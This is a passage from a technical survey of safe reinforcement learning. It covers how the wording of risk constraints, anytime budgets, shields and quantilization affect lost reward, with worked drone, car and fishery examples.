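When the car also has to avoid highways and populated places, it still leaves home on Gray Street but then takes Merrick Road, Pleasant Street, State Street and Oak Road, for a total of five roads instead of three. On task 2, this raises the loss from 22.35% to 94.43%, so the added restrictions account for about three quarters of the total. They account for about half of the loss on task 1 and only 8% on task 3, so their effect depends heavily on the trip.

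The 94.43% loss on task 2 measures time, so the detour ratio, which compares distances, may be well below 1.94. A mile takes 48 seconds on a highway at the speed limit and 80 seconds on a county road. If the car swapped a highway for a county road of the same length, that part of the trip would take 67% longer without any extra distance.

(By the formal definition, adding examples gives the car more actions to copy, which could only lower its loss. Since the loss rises, the final rule in the table evidently requires cautious driving and avoidance together.)

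### The tolerance series and the convex curve

The duties let us test the prediction that each further tightening of a limit loses at least as much reward as the one before. The table gives losses at tolerances of 9, 6 and 3, and its row for the cautious examples also gives the loss at zero tolerance. A tolerance of zero rules out every breach of duty, so the car must drive at normal speed in light traffic and at low speed in heavy traffic, exactly as in those examples.

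| Change in tolerance | Added loss, task 1 | Added loss, task 2 | Added loss, task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 9 to 6 | 4.05 points | 4.65 points | 2.50 points |
| from 6 to 3 | 4.11 points | 4.72 points | 2.93 points |
| from 3 to 0 | 5.06 points | 5.83 points | 3.62 points |

On all three tasks, each step adds more loss than the last, as the theory predicts. On the first two, the curves are almost straight between 9 and 3 and steeper near zero. This agreement is more a consistency check than independent evidence, because the researchers computed the car's policies with a linear program, for which convexity is a theorem. The check could still have failed, because the theorem concerns the loss from the start of the trip, while the table reports the largest loss in any state.

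The researchers did not report results for looser tolerances, but if the curve for task 1 stays convex, it lies above the straight line through the losses at 6 and 9. That line reaches zero at about 15, so the car would need a tolerance of at least about 15 before the duties stopped slowing it down.

The car's behaviour at a tolerance of 9 also matches the prediction that, with a single limit, an optimal policy needs to choose at random in at most one of the states it visits. On the trip from home to the office, the car uses its tolerance on the first road, where it drives at normal speed in heavy traffic and chooses at random between normal and high speed in light traffic. It keeps to the cautious speeds on the remaining roads.

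### How experts set the limits

The seven experts who compared limits with changes to the reward had experience with Markov decision processes but not with ethics. Their car had to reach the office from any starting place. Every policy they made with a limit averaged exactly one minor breach per trip, the most the rules allowed. When breaking a rule saves time, an optimal policy should use the whole allowance without exceeding it.

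Changing the reward produced some policies that exceeded that allowance and others that stayed under it, probably because a penalty alone does not determine the number of breaches. That number also depends on which roads are on the car's route, so the expert has to find it by trial and error.

### How far the figures apply elsewhere

The percentages from both simulations are specific to the maps used. Even within one city, the strictest driving rule causes losses from 30% to 94%, depending on the trip. The percentages also depend on assumed values that a real operator would have to measure. On a county road, for example, the cautious speeds add 29% to driving time if pedestrian traffic is heavy 20% of the time, but 40% if it is heavy half the time.

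Svegliato and colleagues warn that a car can comply only as well as its model of the world and its rules allow. If the rules cover pedestrians but not wildlife, the car may drive too fast where animals cross, and its calculated loss will be lower than it would be under the rules the designers wanted. The researchers recommend telling the car's owners about such gaps. They also say their ethical frameworks are simplified and may miss important parts of each theory.

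The reasoning behind the upper bounds and the convex curve applies to maps of any size, but method loss is harder to detect in larger problems. In the drone's world of 16 cells, comparing 20 settings was enough to reveal a loss of 11.7 points. A designer who trains a large controller only once has nothing to compare it with, and may attribute lost reward to the safety limit when a better search would have recovered it.

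## How the wording of the constraint changes its price

A rule such as "keep the risk below 10%" can apply to each moment of a trip, to the trip as a whole or to every position the agent might reach. Each reading permits different policies, so how much the constraint reduces the agent's performance depends on its wording, even when the number stays the same.

### Five limits on one trip

Suppose a drone can take six routes past a playground. It loses 1 point per step, and flying over the playground neither ends nor lengthens the trip. The harm signal is 1 for each step over the playground.

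| Route (invented example) | Steps | What can happen | Expected steps over the playground | Chance of any crossing | Highest chance at one moment | Highest risk from any position on the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 6 | always crosses for 2 steps | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fence | 7 | three exposed steps, each with an 8% chance of a one-step crossing | 0.24 | 22% | 8% | 22% |
| Hedge | 8 | wind blows 16% of trips into a corner, and half of those cross for 3 steps | 0.24 | 8% | 8% | 50% |
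| Lane | 10 | wind blows 12% of trips into a corner, and half of those cross for 1 step | 0.06 | 6% | 6% | 50% |
| Road | 12 | one exposed step, with a 5% chance of a one-step crossing | 0.05 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| River | 15 | never crosses | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The direct route earns the most reward. Let U be the set of positions over the playground and sₜ the drone's position at time t. If the drone must commit to one route, five limits that could all be summarized as "be safe" each lead to a different route.

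| Constraint | Formula | Shortest permitted route | Price in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk at each moment | P(sₜ in U) ≤ 0.1 for every t | Fence, 7 steps | 1 |
| Risk over the whole trip | P(sₜ in U for some t) ≤ 0.1 | Hedge, 8 steps | 2 |
| Expected total harm | E[number of t with sₜ in U] ≤ 0.1 | Lane, 10 steps | 4 |
| Risk from every position | P(a later crossing, given position s) ≤ 0.1 for every s reached before a crossing | Road, 12 steps | 6 |
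| Absolute ban | P(sₜ in U for some t) = 0 | River, 15 steps | 9 |

Part of this order holds in general. Any policy that meets the limit on expected harm also meets the limit for the whole trip, and any policy that meets the trip limit also meets the limit for each moment. The limit on the risk from every position is at least as strict as the trip limit, because it covers the starting position, but it can be looser or stricter than the limit on expected harm. For example, if a gust on the road route held the drone over the playground for three steps, the expected harm would be 0.15, which is above the limit, although the risk from every position would still be 5%.

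Mixed policies, which choose a route by a weighted coin flip, reduce some of these losses. Under the trip limit, the drone could take the fence route on 14% of trips and the hedge route on the rest, which reduces the extra steps from 2 to 1.86 on average. A coin flip doesn't help under the limit that applies at every position, because a drone that has just set off along the fence faces a 22% risk.

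### Limits for a moment and limits for a trip

Limiting the risk at each moment gives little protection over a long task. If the risk is 0.1% at each of 1,000 moments and the moments are independent, the chance of at least one violation is 63%. Engineers still use such limits for tasks without a fixed end because, under mild assumptions, the probability that a system stays safe forever is zero, so no policy could meet a limit on the risk of the whole run. Schmid and colleagues, who give this explanation, consider a limit on the whole run more meaningful for tasks that end.

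A limit on expected harm has a different weakness. Chen and colleagues point out that it can permit a violation on every run, as long as the total harm stays within the limit. With a limit of 2, for example, the drone could take the direct route every time. Researchers often choose this kind of limit because standard learning methods can calculate how a small change to the policy affects expected harm. According to Chen and colleagues, no formula existed for how such a change affects the probability of a violation until they derived one in earlier work. Their later paper improves the formula so that estimates from sample runs vary less.

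Chen and colleagues also bound how much reward designers lose by limiting expected harm instead of using a trip limit. Suppose a run has T + 1 moments and the risk limit is δ. A limit of δ on the expected number of unsafe moments is at least as strict as the trip limit, and a limit of δ(T + 1) is at least as loose, because a run with a violation contains at most T + 1 unsafe moments. The best reward under the trip limit therefore lies between the best rewards under these two limits. With 16 moments and δ = 0.1, the drone's trip takes 10 steps under the strict version, 8 under the trip limit and 7 under the loose version.

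For mixed policies, the theorem shows that the difference is at most δT times the strict limit's marginal price per unsafe moment. The actual difference can be much smaller. In the example, the marginal price is 16.7 steps, so the bound is 1.5 × 16.7 = 25 steps, but the actual difference is about 1.5 steps. The bound shrinks to 1.25 steps at a risk limit of 0.1%, and at zero the limits coincide because each becomes an absolute ban.

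### A budget that must never run out

Some limits concern a quantity that the agent uses up, such as fuel. McMahan and Zhu (2024), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study constraints of the form

P(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_k ≤ B for every k) = 1,

where c_t is the harm signal at time t and B is the budget. The running total must stay within the budget at every moment and on every possible run. They give the example of a car, which cannot run on the fuel it expects to have. Refuelling counts as negative harm, which is why the limit must hold throughout the trip and not only at the end.

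On the six routes, a budget of two steps over the playground permits the direct route, so the constraint adds no steps. It excludes the fence route, although only about one trip in 2,000 along the fence would exceed the budget. The constraint limits how much harm a single trip can do, regardless of how often trips do harm. A budget just below 2 makes the drone take the lane, which adds four steps, and tightening the budget to 1 adds no more. A budget of zero is an absolute ban on flying over the playground.

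McMahan and Zhu prove that such jumps are a general feature. The best achievable reward can fall sharply after a tiny change in the budget. Random choices cannot smooth the fall, because for any random policy that respects the budget, some deterministic policy also respects it and earns at least as much. The curve of lost reward against budget, which is convex for the other limits, therefore need not be convex here.

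The agent also has to keep track of how much of the budget it has used. Suppose a drone with a budget of one step over the playground reaches a corner it could cut across. If no gust has already carried it over the playground, it may take the shortcut. Without a record of earlier crossings, it must either always go around or risk exceeding the budget.

Finding the best policy is also computationally hard. McMahan and Zhu show that the problem includes the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items a bag can carry. At each step the agent takes or leaves an item, whose value is the reward and whose weight is the harm. Finding the best policy is therefore NP-hard even with one state and two actions. With two budgets, it is NP-hard just to find a policy that stays within both. If the limit is on expected harm instead, a linear program can find the best policy efficiently.

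These results describe the worst case. If harm comes in a few round amounts, such as whole steps over a playground, the planner can add the running total of harm to the state and solve an ordinary Markov decision process. If harm is measured more finely, McMahan and Zhu give algorithms that reach the best reward but may exceed the budget by a small margin chosen in advance.

### Limits that hold in every state

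A trip limit restricts only the risk measured from the start, so it permits a policy that is safe on average but very dangerous in some situations. Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2021), in *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, want a policy that respects the limit in every state where this is possible and takes the least dangerous action everywhere else. In the six-route example, a rule with this exception would add 2 steps to the route instead of 6. The corner on the hedge route has no safer way out, so a drone that the wind blows there would no longer break the rule. Unlike the strict version, this rule doesn't make designers avoid such places in advance, because it only tells the drone what to do once it is in one.

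Lee and colleagues also require a policy without random choices, because such a policy is easier to explain. They found that a simple learning method may never settle on one. In their example, an agent has a failure state on its left and a second state on its right. It moves in the direction it chooses with probability 0.7 and in the opposite direction otherwise. From the second state, it reaches the goal with probability 0.3 and returns with probability 0.7.

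An agent that always chooses left fails 88.6% of the time, compared with 58.8% if it always chooses right. Choosing left still earns more reward, because every step loses a point and a quick failure ends the run. A risk limit of 85% rules out the left action, which reduces the agent's reward by 1.40 points with the paper's discount factor of 0.95.

The learning method fails because it evaluates each action assuming that the agent will follow its current policy afterwards. When that policy is to go right, a single move left has an estimated risk of 82.4%, which is within the limit, so the agent switches to going left. But always going left has a risk of 88.6%, which is over the limit, so the agent switches back, and the cycle repeats forever.

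The paper's remedy is to keep an action banned once its estimated risk has exceeded the limit. The agent tries left once, then stays with right. But early estimates are often wrong, and a permanent ban based on one can exclude a good action. *Uniformly constrained reinforcement learning* (2023), a later article by the same researchers, describes this problem and presents another method that provably settles but gives more cautious policies. The article then loosens this method to recover some of the lost reward. The extra caution is method loss because the risk limit does not require it.

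### Tasks that can fail for good

A drone that crashes never reaches its goal. Planners call a state from which the goal can't be reached a dead end. They usually try to minimise the expected cost of reaching the goal, but this can't rank policies if every policy has some chance of hitting a dead end, because a failed trip has infinite cost and so every policy's expected cost is infinite.

A common solution is to minimise the probability of failure first and consider trip length only among the safest policies. This can make a trip much longer for almost no gain in safety. In the four-route example, a planner that treated any crossing as a failure would choose the extra route, with 30 steps and a 0.9% risk, over route D, with 12 steps and a 1% risk.

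*Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability* (Otsubo, 2024) replaces this strict priority with a threshold. Among policies whose probability of failure is at most ε, the planner chooses the one with the lowest average travel cost on successful trips. In a simulation, a robot had to cross a walled square containing two obstacles, with a random steering error of up to 15 degrees. The table shows the results of 100,000 trips with each policy.

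| Policy | Average travel cost of successful trips | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest probability of failure first | 19.34 | 9 |
| Probability of failure at most 5% | 16.10 | 3,014 |

The first policy usually took a long detour around one obstacle, while the second more often took the shorter, riskier side. The detour reduced the failure rate from 3% to about 0.01% and added roughly 100 units of travel for each collision prevented. Otsubo considers the first policy too conservative, and the extra travel may be too much for a robot that bumps into boxes, but few people would object to it if the obstacles were pedestrians.

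The second policy also used only 3 of the 5 percentage points it was allowed. Part of the difference comes from an approximation in the method, which in effect adds a 0.1% chance of failure to every step before the goal. Over about 16 steps, this uses roughly 1.5 points of the allowance.

### Cheap failures

A threshold does not fix everything, because a planner that counts the travel cost of failed trips can benefit from failing early. Roche, Watanabe and Chanel (2026), in *Minimizing Conditional Cost with Goal-Reachability Guarantee in Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends*, give an example with two routes. The safe one always succeeds and costs 20. The risky one succeeds 40% of the time at a cost of 25, and otherwise fails after a cost of 5. If each failure also brings a penalty of 10, the expected cost of the risky route is

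0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × (5 + 10) = 19.

The planner prefers the risky route, although that route fails more often and takes longer when it succeeds. Requiring a success rate of at least 70% only partly helps, because the best mixed policy still takes the risky route on half of its trips, with an expected cost of 19.5. A penalty above 11.7 would make the safe route better, but designers would have to find that threshold separately for each task.

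Roche and colleagues instead minimise the average cost of successful trips, subject to a minimum success rate:

minimise E[cost | success] subject to P(success) ≥ p.

The safe route is now better at any required success rate, because 20 is less than 25. This aim suits a fleet of firefighting drones whose operator cares how many drones arrive and how fast, but not how long a drone flew before crashing.

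The best action may now depend on the cost a trip has already accumulated, and this creates a new incentive to fail. Suppose half of all trips arrive after 10 steps, while delays would make the other half arrive after 40. If all of them arrive, the average is 25 steps. If only 80% must succeed, the planner can let two fifths of the delayed trips fail, which lowers the average for successful trips to (0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 40) / 0.8 = 21.25 steps. This average excludes failed trips, so it improves when a late drone crashes. Designers who use this objective need a success threshold they would accept even if the planner failed on purpose.

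In tests on 16 maps, the method reduced the average cost of successful trips by 10% to 50% compared with putting safety first, and by about 60% at most. These averages cover thresholds across the whole range, including very low ones. On the one map the researchers describe in detail, the cost fell from 47.1 to 28.4, but the policy reached the goal on just 2% of its trips. The largest savings are therefore weak evidence about tasks in which most trips have to succeed.

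### Using the risk allowance on purpose

Whenever more risk earns more reward, an optimal mixed policy uses all the risk it is allowed, even if designers meant the limit as a tolerance for accidents. A limit on probability treats deliberate and accidental violations alike. In Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's windy-drone experiment, the drone could avoid the playground on 99.8% of trips. With a 25% limit, a constrained-optimal policy would fly over it on a quarter of trips, nearly always because that route earns more reward.

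Such a policy is defensible only if the designers chose 25% of trips as an acceptable frequency of crossings. In that case, planned crossings at that rate are acceptable too, because children in the playground face the same danger whatever the reason for the flight. If the designers chose 25% because they expected the wind to cause some unavoidable crossings, they set the limit more than a hundred times too high.

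Schmid and colleagues warn that an optimal policy may turn to unsafe actions when the safe ones have a high cost. In one of their two examples, a simulated vehicle had to stay out of a restricted area for the whole trip with a probability of 90% while remaining close to a target point. Once it entered the area, the whole trip counted as unsafe, so it continued through instead of leaving. This lowered its average cost to 7,260, compared with 7,580 for a policy that was penalized for every moment inside and left as quickly as it could.

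The second case is a fishery. The manager wants to catch as much as possible over 100 time steps while keeping the stock above 13 units throughout, with a probability of 75%. Below that level, the stock almost never recovers. The optimal policy caught 130.1 units. When the stock was in serious danger, the policy caught whatever was left, since trying to save the stock would have meant giving up a large catch for a small chance of success.

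One proposed remedy, a penalty for every unsafe moment, delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. The policy protected the fish until near the end, then crashed the stock because few moments remained to be penalised. Its catch was 121.7 units. Such a penalty can also favour the more dangerous of two policies. Schmid and colleagues compare a 10% risk of becoming unsafe at the start of a three-step task with a 20% risk at the last step. The early violation counts three times, so the first policy has a higher expected penalty (0.3 against 0.2), although it fails half as often.

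According to Schmid and colleagues, a limit on the whole trip suits tasks that restart from the same state many times and in which the constraint no longer matters after a violation. A fishery meets neither condition. They leave other formulations to future work, but the limits compared above offer some options:

- A strict limit on the risk from every state prevents the agent from choosing an action that is likely to cause harm, however rarely the situation arises. In the six-route example, it triples the price from 2 steps to 6.
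- A limit just above the unavoidable risk leaves little for the agent to use on purpose. But it comes close to putting safety first, so it can force the same long detours.
- Designers can ban planned violations and set a separate risk limit for accidents. With a 10% trip limit, this adds nothing to the price in the six-route example, because the drone would not use the direct route anyway.

The ban on planned violations has a loophole. If half of all trips from a certain corner cross the playground, a drone that heads for that corner is not planning a crossing, but its designers may well think it should have stayed away. They would still have to decide how likely a violation must be before it counts as planned.

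### Staying close to a trusted policy

All of these constraints require designers to say what counts as harm. When they can't list every possible harm, they can limit how far the agent departs from a policy they trust, such as the recorded behaviour of careful human pilots. Laidlaw and colleagues did this with penalties. Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, is another method, and it gives a simple guarantee about harm that nobody has specified.

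Let p(a) be the probability that the trusted policy takes action a. A quantilizer ranks the actions by expected reward, keeps the best ones until their combined probability under p is q, and picks one of these at random in proportion to p(a). With q = 0.1, it imitates the best tenth of what the pilots do. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so for any harm h(a) that is never negative,

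E[h under the quantilizer] ≤ (1/q) × E[h under the trusted policy].

If the pilots' routes disturb an unrecorded nesting site on 0.2% of flights, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 disturbs it on at most 2% of flights. A reward-optimal policy has no such bound, and it disturbs the nests on every flight if the best route passes over them.

The reward lost by quantilizing depends on how rewards are distributed over the trusted policy's actions. If they are uniform between 0 and 1, the best fraction q of actions has rewards spread evenly between 1 − q and 1, which average 1 − q/2. The best single action earns 1, so quantilizing loses an average reward of q/2.

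| Fraction q | Average reward | Price | Harm, as a multiple of the trusted level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the trusted policy itself) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | at most 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | at most 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.005 | at most 100 |

If k = 1/q is the permitted multiple of harm, the lost reward is 1/(2k). This curve is also convex, so each equal reduction in k loses more reward than the last. Lowering k from 10 to 5 loses another 0.05, while lowering it from 2 to 1 loses another 0.25.

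No policy that keeps every action's probability within k times its trusted level earns more than the quantilizer, which gives the best actions as much probability as this limit allows. A simpler method is to draw ten actions from the trusted policy and take the best. Like the quantilizer with k = 10, it causes at most ten times the trusted policy's expected harm, but with uniform rewards it loses 1/11, or about 0.09, in expected reward instead of 0.05.

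When rewards are spread uniformly, quantilization loses little reward because many actions are nearly as good as the best. But if one action in a thousand earns 100 and the rest earn nothing, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 averages 1 and loses 99% of the achievable reward. With q = 0.001 it loses nothing, but the bound on harm is then 1,000 times the trusted level. For the pilots, whose routes disturb the nests on 0.2% of flights, that bound would permit a disturbance on every flight.

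The guarantee also weakens quickly if the agent quantilizes one step at a time. With q = 0.5 at each of 12 steps, a whole route can become 2¹², or 4,096, times as likely as under the trusted policy. Choosing a whole route from the better half of the pilots' routes limits the multiple to 2, but the planner must then compare whole routes instead of single moves.

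## Losses added by shields, filters and imperfect search

A safety limit determines how much reward the best permitted policy can earn, but the software that enforces the limit often produces a worse policy. A shield may block actions that the limit allows, and a search may stop before it finds the best policy. If designers know how the environment behaves, they can often work out how much of the lost reward comes from the limit and how much from the software.

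### Splitting an observed loss

Let π_m be the policy that a method produces. If it meets the limit, the observed loss splits into two parts:

J(π\*) − J(π_m) = [ J(π\*) − J(π_c) ] + [ J(π_c) − J(π_m) ].

The reward lost to the constraint is J(π\*) − J(π_c), and the method loss is J(π_c) − J(π_m). Planning without the constraint gives J(π\*), and running the method gives J(π_m). Designers also need J(π_c), the reward of the constrained-optimal policy. For small problems, they can find it with a linear program or by checking every policy.

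In the four-route example, suppose the software chooses route D under a 5% risk limit. The observed loss is 6 steps. The best mixed policy under that limit averages 10.22 steps, so the limit itself accounts for 4.22 of the 6 lost steps, and the method loss is the remaining 1.78.

Bounds on the optimum are often enough. The optimum is at least as good as any permitted policy, and the Lagrangian gives an upper bound on how good it can be. Suppose the designers know only that route C meets the limit in 11 steps and that no permitted policy averages fewer than 9.5. The method loss is then between 1 and 2.5 steps, and the loss from the constraint itself is between 3.5 and 5.

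The split makes sense only if the method's policy meets the limit. Route B loses 2 steps, less than the loss due to the limit, only because it breaks the 5% limit. The split also depends on which policies the designers would accept. If the drone must commit to one route, the best permitted route is C, so the loss due to the limit rises to 5 steps and the loss due to the method falls to 1.

### How a shield works

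A simple probabilistic shield works in four steps:

1. For every state s, compute β(s), the lowest probability of ever entering an unsafe state from there. It is 1 in an unsafe state, and elsewhere β(s) = min over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) β(s′).
2. Compute the risk of each action, Σ P(s′ | s, a) β(s′).
3. Block every action whose risk exceeds a fixed bound.
4. Let the agent choose among the remaining actions. If there are none, take the least risky action.

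The bound applies to one action at a time, but designers usually care about the whole mission. Suppose a drone's chance of flying over a playground during a mission must not exceed 10%. On its first step, wind blows it into a corner on 20% of trips. On the rest, it ends up on a safe street and needs 6 more steps. From the corner, it can take a 6-step route with a 30% chance of flying over the playground or a 16-step route with no risk.

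A drone that always takes the short way has a mission risk of 0.2 × 30% = 6%, which is within the limit. The price of the constraint is therefore zero. But a shield with a 10% bound blocks the short way, because that action has a 30% risk once the drone is in the corner. The shield adds 10 steps to one trip in five, or 2 steps on average, and all of this is method loss. (If the designers had wanted a 10% limit on the risk from every position, the same 2 steps would be the price of that stricter constraint.)

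The same bound can also be too loose. Suppose another drone can take two shortcuts, each with an 8% risk. The shield allows both, for a combined risk of 15.4%, because it evaluates the first as if the drone would take no further risks. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, say that an earlier probabilistic shield had no formal guarantee and could break the safety requirement in practice.

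### Carrying the remaining risk allowance

The shield that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues propose adds a number q to each state, the highest risk that the agent may still take from there. At the start, q is the mission limit. When the agent chooses an action, it also assigns an allowance α(s′) to each state that might follow. The shield requires that

Σ P(s′ | s, a) α(s′) ≤ q and α(s′) ≥ β(s′).

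The first condition keeps the average allowance within the current allowance. The second stops the agent from committing to a lower risk than any policy could achieve. The agent may also choose at random between two actions, and the first condition then applies to their average.

In the corner example, the drone can assign an allowance of 30% to the corner and 0% to the street. The average is 6%, so the shield permits the short way and there is no method loss. In the example with two shortcuts, the drone uses most of its allowance on the first. If it gets past safely, it has an allowance of 2.2% left, since 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.022 is about 0.10. It can then take the second shortcut on at most about 27% of such trips.

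The researchers prove that every policy that chooses actions based on the current state and allowance meets the mission limit. With exact values of β, the best of these policies is also optimal for the original problem. In their setting, reward is discounted but risk is not, so a policy based only on the current state may not be optimal. The allowance supplies the memory that an optimal policy may need.

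The shield needs estimates of β that are never too low. Ordinary value iteration, which repeats the calculation in step 1 until the numbers settle, approaches β from below, so the method uses a version that also gives an upper bound. An upper bound that is too high causes some method loss. If some policy is strictly safer than the limit requires, this loss shrinks to zero as the bound improves.

They tested the shield with a standard learning algorithm on six simulated tasks.

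| Task | States | Risk limit | Return with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour bomb (two grids) | 81 and 900 | 5% | 1 or almost 1 |
| Bridge crossing (two grids) | 400 each | 1% | 1 or almost 1 |
| Media streaming | 462 | 0.1% | improved during training, but stayed below 0 |
| Pacman | over 100,000 | 1% | higher than two other constrained methods |

The agent stayed within the risk limit on every task, both during and after training. On the four grids, its return was close to the maximum of 1, so the losses from the safety constraint and from the method were both close to zero. These returns are limited evidence of a small loss, because the agent earned its one point for arriving, however long the trip took. On the bridge grids, the direct path was too dangerous, so the agent had to find a bridge or go around a lake of lava. If the shield made that detour longer than necessary, the reported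 return would barely change.

In the media-streaming task, an agent fills a buffer and loses a point whenever the buffer is empty. The safety constraint allows at most a 0.1% chance that the agent uses its fast setting for more than 20 of the 40 steps. Safety reduces the reward in this task, but we cannot tell how much of the loss the shield caused without knowing the best reward achievable under the constraint.

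The shield needs to know the probabilities that affect safety, but it doesn't need to know the reward. For Pacman, the risk calculation left out the coins because only the ghost is dangerous. The extra number in each state also makes the problem larger, which can slow learning. Training took longer with a shield than without one, especially on the bridge grids.

### A shield without a model

A later shield, from *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025), does not require the environment's probabilities. It limits expected harm and estimates the least harm that can follow each action. When the agent's proposed choices would exceed its remaining harm allowance, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated harm. For example, if the allowance is 10, the proposal has an expected harm of 16 and the safest action has 4, the shield gives each a weight of one half (ignoring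 discounting).

The later shield divides the allowance by a fixed rule. After a random event, every possible next state gets the same allowance on top of its own minimum harm. In the corner example, the drone gets a 10% allowance in the corner and another 10% on the street, where it doesn't need one. As a result, it can take the short way from the corner only a third of the time.

| Method (invented example, 10% mission limit) | Short way from the corner | Mission risk | Average steps | Method loss |
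|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best plan | always | 6% | 7 | 0 |
| Bound of 10% on every action | never | 0% | 9 | 2 |
| Same extra allowance in every next state | 1/3 of the time | 2% | 8.33 | 1.33 |
| Agent divides the allowance | always | 6% | 7 | 0 |

This fits the paper's theory, which shows that the shield preserves the optimum only in environments without randomness. The researchers suggest that an agent could learn where an allowance is most useful.

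Their safety guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the estimated harm. If no estimate is wrong by more than Δ, expected harm exceeds the limit by at most 2Δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor for harm. With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.01, this bound allows an excess of up to 2, which is 20% of a limit of 10.

The tests covered six simulated robot tasks, each run three times, with a harm limit of 10 on four tasks and 5 on the other two. The robot stayed within the limit throughout the two tasks with a speed limit, and came within it after a few steps on the two tasks where it circled an area. On the two tasks where it had to reach a goal among hazards, average harm was below the limit, but the variation between runs extended above it.

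On the goal tasks, two other methods earned more reward than the new shield but broke the limit. That difference does not measure method loss, since a policy that breaks the limit can earn more than the constrained optimum. On a task with a hopping robot, another method, PPO-Saute, also kept within the limit and earned more than the new shield, so the shield's method loss was at least the difference between them. On both circling tasks, PPO-Saute was safe but earned less than the shield.

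### Comparing an action with a backup policy

Some shields compare an action's risk with that of a backup policy instead of a fixed bound. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) describes a shield that overrides an action only if it is riskier than the backup policy's choice by more than a threshold η. This helps when even the backup policy is in danger. If its risk is 50%, a fixed bound of 10% blocks every action, while the relative rule still allows any action that is no riskier than the backup.

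If the risk estimates are accurate and the threshold is zero, the shielded agent is at least as safe as the backup policy, measured from the start of a run. A higher threshold η gives the agent more freedom, but the extra risk over a run can be as much as η/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a threshold of 0.1 percentage points can add 10 percentage points of risk.

The paper also bounds the reward lost to overrides. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, unsafe states end the task, and the agent learns in a modified task where an override ends the run with a penalty of 1. If the learned policy is within ε of the best one for that task, its loss compared with any other policy π is at most

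2P(π)/(1 − γ) + ε,

where P(π) is the discounted probability that the shield would override π at some point. If π is the constrained-optimal policy, this bounds the method loss. For example, if the shield would override that policy with a probability of 1%, the loss is at most 2% of the highest conceivable return, plus ε. If it would never override that policy, only the learning error ε remains.

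The relative rule can still be too cautious. In the corner example, if the backup policy takes the long way, the rule blocks the short way at any threshold below 30 points. The rule keeps the drone almost as safe as a backup policy that takes no risk, even though the mission limit allows a 10% risk.

### Removing the shield

A shield changes what an agent does, but not necessarily what it would do without the shield. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested this on 24 random grids of 12 by 12 cells. Each grid had 10 walls, 10 pits that each deducted 10 points and ended the run, 10 coins worth 5 points each, and a goal worth 10 points. They required the agent to avoid all the coins with a probability above 0.75, a rule they chose because it conflicts with earning reward. The agent had to discover the rewards by exploring.

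A shield blocked every action that would break the rule. When the agent adjusted its policy only to earn more reward, it ended with an average reward near zero. Without the shield, the same policy would have followed the rule with an average probability below 0.2. The researchers report these results for certain initial guesses about the rewards. One likely reason for the low compliance is that the shield kept the agent away from the coins without giving it any incentive to avoid them.

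The reward and safety of a shielded agent depend on both its policy and the shield. Designers who measure the agent's lost reward with the shield on cannot assume that the loss, or the agent's safety, will be the same with the shield off.

The researchers also combined the shield with their alternating search, which raises the probability of compliance whenever it is too low. They suggest that designers could then remove the shield to save computing time. But the average probability levelled off somewhat below 0.75, so without the shield the policy would still have broken the rule on average. Wagener and colleagues address the problem more directly by penalising the agent for every override during training, so their policy has a safety guarantee even after the shield is removed.

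### Cautious estimates of success

A method can lose reward even without a shield if it underestimates how safe a policy is. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that must, with at least a given probability, reach a goal without entering an unsafe state. The method uses a certificate, a number that never exceeds the true probability of success. The certificate discounts success by the time it takes, so a policy certain to succeed after T steps gets only γᵀ.

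With γ = 0.99, a certain arrival after 100 steps gets a certificate of 37%. If the designers require 90%, the certificate cannot confirm any trip longer than 10 steps. A method that relied on it would reject safe policies or needlessly favour short trips. Pan and colleagues therefore adjust for the average discount on successful trips. They prove that their learning method converges, but only to a local optimum of the adjusted problem.

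### Local search

Methods that search for a permitted policy directly can also stop too early. The local search of Makarova and Abbas, for example, guarantees only a local optimum. It calculates the probability of success from each state. At each state, it then keeps the actions whose probability of success is at least the required λ, and switches to the most valuable of them if that improves the policy. It stops when a full pass through the states changes nothing.

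The researchers compared the result with the best policy that picks one fixed action in each state, which they found by checking every possibility.

| Task | Requirement | Best fixed policy | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four states | reach a target, probability at least 0.4 | 71.05 | 71.05 |
| Four states | reach a target before another state, at least 0.56 | 69.98 | 69.98 |
| Six states | reach a target, at least 0.3 | 78.71 | 26.03 |
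| Six states | reach a goal before a hazard, at least 0.85 | 168.42 | a local optimum below this |

The third result shows how a search can get stuck. In one cell, the robot can go east to the target or south, which sometimes takes it to a second cell. Going south is worth 14.64 if the robot then goes east from the second cell, and 78.71 if it goes west. The search switched the action in the first cell from south to east, which raised the value from 14.64 to 26.03. The robot then never reached the second cell, so changing the action there did not affect the value from the start. Switching only the first cell back to south would have lowered the value again. To reach the best policy, the search would have had to change both actions at once.

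The two six-state tasks use the same world and rewards, so a policy worth 168.42 is available when no requirement applies. The 0.3 requirement therefore lowers the best value a fixed policy can reach by at least 168.42 − 78.71 = 89.71, and the search loses a further 52.68. A designer who saw only the search's result would attribute the whole loss of at least 142.39 to the requirement, although up to 37% of it came from the search.

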